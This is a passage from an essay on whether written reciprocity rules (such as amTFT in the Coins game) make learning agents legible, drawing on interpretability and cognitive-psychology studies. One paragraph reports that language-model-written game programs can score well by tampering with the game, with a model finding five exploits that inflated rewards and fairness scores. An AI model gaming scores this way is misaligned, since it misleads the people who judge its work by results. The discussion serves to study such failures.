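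Cooperation was also less secure in Coins. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. Agents instructed to avoid exploiting others could survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Coins, agents told only to maximise their own score took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, while Coins requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to code.

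Even short programs can be hard to predict when all their code is available. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With the strategies' names hidden, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

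In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for ten players in Cleanup and in Gathering, a game about collecting apples. The best programs in Cleanup adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution and earned 2.75 points per step as a group, while a simple learning algorithm lost 0.16.

These programs are readable throughout because they call ordinary functions for finding paths and aiming, and no neural networks. They can do this because the game gives them the exact position of every player, apple and piece of waste. A program that had only the pixels of Pong would first have to find the ball and the paddles. If the designer used a network for that, the code would again depend on a learned part.

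The programs also don't show whether readable code can handle an untrustworthy partner, because all ten players run the same program. Gallego explains in the later study of Cleanup that this makes cooperation a matter of planning for the whole group, whereas reciprocity is meant for players with separate interests.

Someone still has to read the code, because a program can score well by tampering with the game. When Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five ways to do this. Some multiplied the reward by as much as 59 and also improved the scores for qualities such as fairness. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the programs using them were unusually cooperative.

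A disclosed strategy isn't always readable. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in plain English and a language model decides what they imply, so the meaning depends on a learned interpreter, as it does for models told to reciprocate. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) let players disclose lists of numbers, which can be the parameters of a neural network. They prove that in some simple games, selfish learners will move towards cooperation if each player's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's numbers. Players can therefore benefit from seeing each other's strategies even when no person could read them.

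## Whether reading the rule tells you what the agent will do

Lerer and Peysakhovich list being "easy to explain" among amTFT's advantages. A few sentences can explain when the agent cooperates and when it punishes. Some of that explanation follows from the written rule, but the rest is true only if the networks learned what the designer intended, and the explanation doesn't distinguish the two parts.

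### Three kinds of transparency and three readers

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training method well enough to know, for example, that it will converge on a single solution.

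Given the debits and the punishment lengths, a person could simulate the written part of amTFT with a pencil. The networks are too large to simulate this way. With the layer sizes that Lerer and Peysakhovich give for Coins, each policy network has about 65,000 weights, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need most of a day to work out a single step.

The rule also seems decomposable, because W stands for the partner's gain from cheating and b for the remaining turns of punishment. But Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. For example, the weight on vaccination in a simple formula for flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age and weak immunity. The debit is similarly fragile because it compares the partner's move with the one C₂ recommends. If the designer retrains C₂, a move that produced a positive debit can produce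 a negative one without any change to the rule.

Lerer and Peysakhovich note that training by selfish self-play may fail to converge, so amTFT is only partly transparent in this sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same term for something easier to achieve, being able to inspect the whole calculation from input to output. Anyone with amTFT's files can rerun every calculation, but they can't necessarily predict its behaviour in a position they haven't tried.

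What counts as legible also depends on the reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, point out that a regulator asking why someone was denied a loan may need a different explanation from a data scientist debugging the model. A reciprocating agent has at least three kinds of reader:

| Reader | What they can usually see | What they want to know |
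|---|---|---|
| Designer | the rule, networks, training games and simulator | where a fault lies and how to fix it |
| Partner | the agent's moves | which behaviour pays |
| Outside examiner | the rule, some records of play and perhaps the networks | how the agent will treat strangers |

These interests can conflict. An examiner who knows T can work out how much cheating the agent tolerates, but a partner who knows it can cheat up to that limit. Lipton describes the same problem in credit scoring, where a lender may choose a readable model and borrowers then learn to manipulate it. By regularly asking for a higher credit limit, they can improve their debt ratio without becoming more able to repay.

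Legibility is also different from accuracy. An agent that always takes the nearest coin is easy to predict but a bad partner, and a network might recognise every theft without anyone understanding how. A proof of good behaviour differs from both, since it can rule out an action without making the agent's reasons any clearer. Theorem 1 is a proof of this kind, but it applies to an ideal amTFT with exact policies and values.

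### Replacing the networks

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed it understood something. He advised them, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

amTFT allows a stricter test. Suppose someone replaces each of its networks with an arbitrary one that takes the same inputs and produces the same kind of output. Any statement about the agent that is still certain to be true follows from the written rule. Any other statement depends on what the networks learned.

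| Statement about amTFT | True with any networks? | What it requires of the networks |
|---|---|---|
| It starts with the policy named cooperative, C₁ | yes | – |
| It switches to D₁ only after W passes T | yes | – |
| It never punishes a partner that always makes the move C₂ recommends | yes | – |
| In the same position, with the same estimates, a larger W never leads to a shorter punishment | yes | – |
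| Once a punishment starts, the partner can't shorten it | yes | – |
| It is nice | no | C₁ does not cheat |
| It is provokable | no | the debits detect cheating, and D₁ hurts the partner |
| It is forgiving | no | C₁ cooperates again after a punishment |
| Its partner does best by cooperating | no | all four policies and the value estimates are good enough |

The statements that remain true are useful. For example, the last "yes" in the table marks a difference from tit-for-tat, which keeps defecting until its partner cooperates. But these statements are about totals, countdowns and the names of policies, and the ones that might fail are those that made tit-for-tat attractive.

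The same rule can even produce an agent that behaves like a pure defector. Suppose someone accidentally stores the selfish policies as C₁ and C₂ and the cooperative ones as D₁ and D₂. The agent now starts by taking every coin. It also judges its partner by the selfish policy, so a partner that steals has a debit of zero. If the selfish policies are an equilibrium, no other move can earn the partner more, so no debit is positive and W passes T only through errors in the estimates. Even then, the agent would "punish" its partner with a spell of cooperation, which benefits the partner, so no value of k would satisfy the written condition.

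Training is unlikely to produce this exact mix-up, because the designer trains the two pairs of policies on different rewards. Smaller differences do occur, as with the agents that shared amTFT's rule but had learned different standards of fairness.

The same test shows how much the written part contributes in other designs. The scripted Coins partner that retaliates after three thefts would still count them correctly, because it counts events on the board. A consequentialist agent would still compare its own score with a threshold, but the threshold would change.

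The rule is easiest to read when a language model is instructed to play tit-for-tat, but in this design it guarantees nothing about how the model will play, because no code outside the model enforces it. An arbitrary network in the model's place could ignore the prompt and defect in the first round.

### The argument that legibility is partly illusory

The replacement test suggests a more general argument:

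1. To know what a rule requires in a particular case, a reader must know how its terms apply to that case.
2. In these agents, trained networks determine how terms such as "cooperate" and "cheat" apply.
3. A reader can't work out from the weights how the networks will apply the terms, and this may differ from what the designer intended, above all off-distribution.
4. So in the cases where it does differ, the rule does not tell the reader what the agent will do.

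The conclusion applies only to those cases. When the networks apply the rule's terms as the reader expects, the rule can be a good guide to what the agent will do. In the Coins tournament, for instance, amTFT did roughly what its description suggests.

A partner might not need to know how the terms apply, as long as it can learn which behaviour earns more reward. In Coins, a new learner came to cooperate with amTFT by playing against it. In Eccles and colleagues' version of Axelrod's principles, an agent is clear if it responds to its partner's behaviour within the same game, since a learning partner could not adapt otherwise.

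This is a good reply if the partner can practise, but Lerer and Peysakhovich designed amTFT to play a single game with a stranger. A game of Coins lasts about 500 turns, so a partner could experience at most twelve of the 41-turn punishments from the earlier example. An examiner, unlike a partner, wants to know how the agent will behave before it meets anyone.

### Human rules also depend on judgement

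Perhaps the most serious objection is that rules written for people have the same weakness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Somebody has to decide, and nobody can find out the answer by examining that person's brain. Lipton notes that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, yet people rely on one another to apply rules every day.

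A rule can depend on trained judgement and still be useful, as the objection says. But Hart also thought general terms have a core of settled meaning, and that doubts arise mainly outside it. A driver and a park keeper learned the word "vehicle" from similar examples, so the driver can predict that the keeper will stop a car. A network can get even the core cases wrong. In Coins, taking the other player's coin is the clearest case of cheating, yet ordinary training gives a Q network almost no evidence about it.

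Explanations can also mislead. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which networks recognise concepts and written logic draws conclusions from them. In one example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car learns only whether it was right to stop. Its network may therefore detect a "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian, because the car stops correctly in either case. If it stopped for a pedestrian, it would then report a red light as the reason.

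The mistake is harmless until the rule changes. A new rule might let the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The car may then drive on when someone is crossing, because its network has labelled that person a red light. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and explain that accuracy in training can't reveal it. They add that people tend to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, because in ordinary logic programming it does.

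Language models are closer to the human case. They learned words such as "exploit" and "lie" from human writing, so a reader can often guess how a model will apply them. But the reader can guess wrong, as they would have with GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted false claims about the rules of rock, paper, scissors.

### How far shortcuts apply to reciprocity

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, where a rule treats two concepts alike. In its example, a network learns to recognise 1 as 2 and 2 as 1 while still satisfying every constraint. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which the network satisfies the constraints trivially without learning the concepts at all.

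A judge of defection could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a network reports whether the partner "stole" or "blocked my path", and a written rule punishes either. If the designer trains the network only on whether punishment was right, the network can swap the two labels without making any mistakes in training. If the designer later removes blocking from the rule in order to tolerate it, the agent will tolerate theft and still punish blocking, which is the opposite of what the new rule appears to require.

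amTFT is less exposed to this problem because the designer trains its policies directly, on separate rewards, instead of training them through the rule. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' detector, which learned from labelled recordings. Direct training makes it more likely that a network learns the intended concept, at least in situations like those in the training data. It doesn't solve the problem of thefts that never occurred in training, so the third premise holds for amTFT mainly off-distribution.

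### Checking the networks instead of reading them

People don't need to read a network if they can show that its errors are small. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues for relying more on expert verification and less on explanation, much as patients rely on medical expertise without understanding how drugs work. If an expert established that every Q estimate was within 0.01 of the truth, the earlier calculation would give a limit on how much a partner could gain before amTFT punished it. That limit might be more useful to an examiner than understanding the network.

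In Coins, such a check is realistic. Each player can occupy any of 25 squares, and the board holds at most one coin, in one of two colours, so there are fewer than 25 × 25 × 51 = 31,875 positions, with four moves for the partner in each. With the cooperative policies fixed, a designer could calculate the true value of every move and compare it with the network's estimate. The designer could also list every position in which C₁ might take the partner's coin. The claim that nobody can know in advance how the networks will apply the terms is therefore too strong for a game this small, even though the weights remain unreadable.

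In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the networks take the screen as input. Even after Lerer and Peysakhovich shrink it to 42 by 42 pixels, it has far too many possible states to check one by one. A designer can measure the networks' average error on a sample of positions, but a guarantee requires knowing the largest error in any position a partner could bring about.

An error bound is also only as useful as the concept it refers to. Marconato and colleagues mention software that can prove statements such as "this car always stops when there is a pedestrian". If the network has learned the wrong concept of a pedestrian, the proof may be sound and still not protect people on the road. Similarly, a perfectly accurate debit measures departures from whatever C₂ learned, even if that is a division of the rewards that the partner has good reason to reject.

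### What the written rule still adds

An agent that learns reciprocity end to end is no easier to predict than one with a written rule. If its only network were replaced with an arbitrary one, nothing about how it responds to its partner would be certain, whereas five of the statements about amTFT would still hold. The argument is therefore a reason to be careful with the words in a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is worthless.

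The rule also helps people find faults, because it leaves a record that an end-to-end network does not. If amTFT punishes a partner that seems innocent, a designer can look up when W passed T, which debits contributed most, and what move C₂ recommended in each of those positions. They can then replace or retrain one part at a time, as Tang and colleagues did with their trained predictor.

This kind of legibility mostly helps after something has gone wrong, because a designer can't tell from the rule alone which positions to check beforehand. Faults can also be hard to trace in a modular agent. The agent never uses C₂ to choose its own moves, so watching it cooperate doesn't directly reveal anything about that network. But C₂ affects both the debits and the length of the punishment, so a fault in it could look like a fault in the judge or a badly chosen value of α.

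### Whether people notice the mistakes of a transparent model

Even when people can see how a model works, they may not use that information well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the formula. One version of the formula used two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight.

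People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, so it was more legible in the sense of easier to simulate. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula. Following them more closely would have helped, because the formula was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its prediction much too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see this figure stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the last experiment, the researchers added a note saying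 the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared.

Someone examining amTFT could make a similar mistake by checking that W had passed T and that the punishment had the right length, but not whether the partner had stolen anything. The comparison is limited because the participants were members of the public estimating house prices, and a designer would know far more about the agent.

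*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even wrong ones. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone. The paper also cites a survey that found that user studies of explanations often had inconsistent results.

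### Reading rules whose terms are exact

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 participants written rules that limited what a team of robots could do in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. Each rule was in a formal notation for statements about time, such as "the robot reaches the flag between steps 5 and 20". No neural network was involved, and every term had an exact meaning.

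Participants chose from three answers and were right only 45 per cent of the time. They tended to assume that the rules worked. They were usually right when a rule guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

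These rules were more complicated than amTFT's, with 17 to 49 symbols each, although within that range the longer ones were not significantly harder. The result still shows that exact terms are not enough for a reader to predict what the agent will do. The reader also has to work out everything the rule allows, and people seem to be better at imagining how a rule succeeds than how it fails. For example, amTFT's threshold lets a partner keep a small gain. This loophole follows from the written rule alone, but a reader who is thinking about how the agent punishes cheats could easily miss it.

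Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable. None of the papers included a test of this claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand a device until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood things such as zips and can openers, then lowered their ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked. The effect was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and researchers have since found it in experts as well as novices.

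Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about a borrower had contributed to the prediction. Participants studied these explanations, rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7, and later tried to predict its output in eight new questions. Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 others took part online.

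| | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after studying the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Average rating after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |
| Expected from guessing | 1.86 | 1.86 |

The participants did better than chance, so they had learned something, but much less than they had thought. The online group remained confident while answering the questions and lowered their ratings only after seeing the results.

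One proposed cause of the illusion, which Chromik and colleagues describe as confusing labels with mechanisms, applies closely to agents like amTFT. People who can name and describe the main parts of a system often assume they understand the whole, even if they know little about what happens inside each part. amTFT has few parts, with familiar names. A reader who knows that the agent has a cooperative policy, a debit and a threshold may not notice how little this reveals about which moves it will count as cheating.

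*Broad effects of shallow understanding* mentions two related causes: people attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones, and they mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly distinguishes knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Knowing how to operate a device is enough for many purposes. A designer can raise T to make amTFT more tolerant without understanding its networks, but needs to know more to predict which harmless moves it will still punish.

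Asking a language model to explain the agent may not dispel the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

The form of the explanation can help, however. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Those who had some familiarity with a problem but weren't confident of solving it did best, and misplaced the least trust, when they saw a list of points for and against the answer. Of the explanations tested, a summary of the AI's reasoning was the worst for this group. A record of amTFT's decisions could also list reasons to doubt each debit, such as an equally good route the partner might have been taking, and mark any position that was rare in the training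 games.
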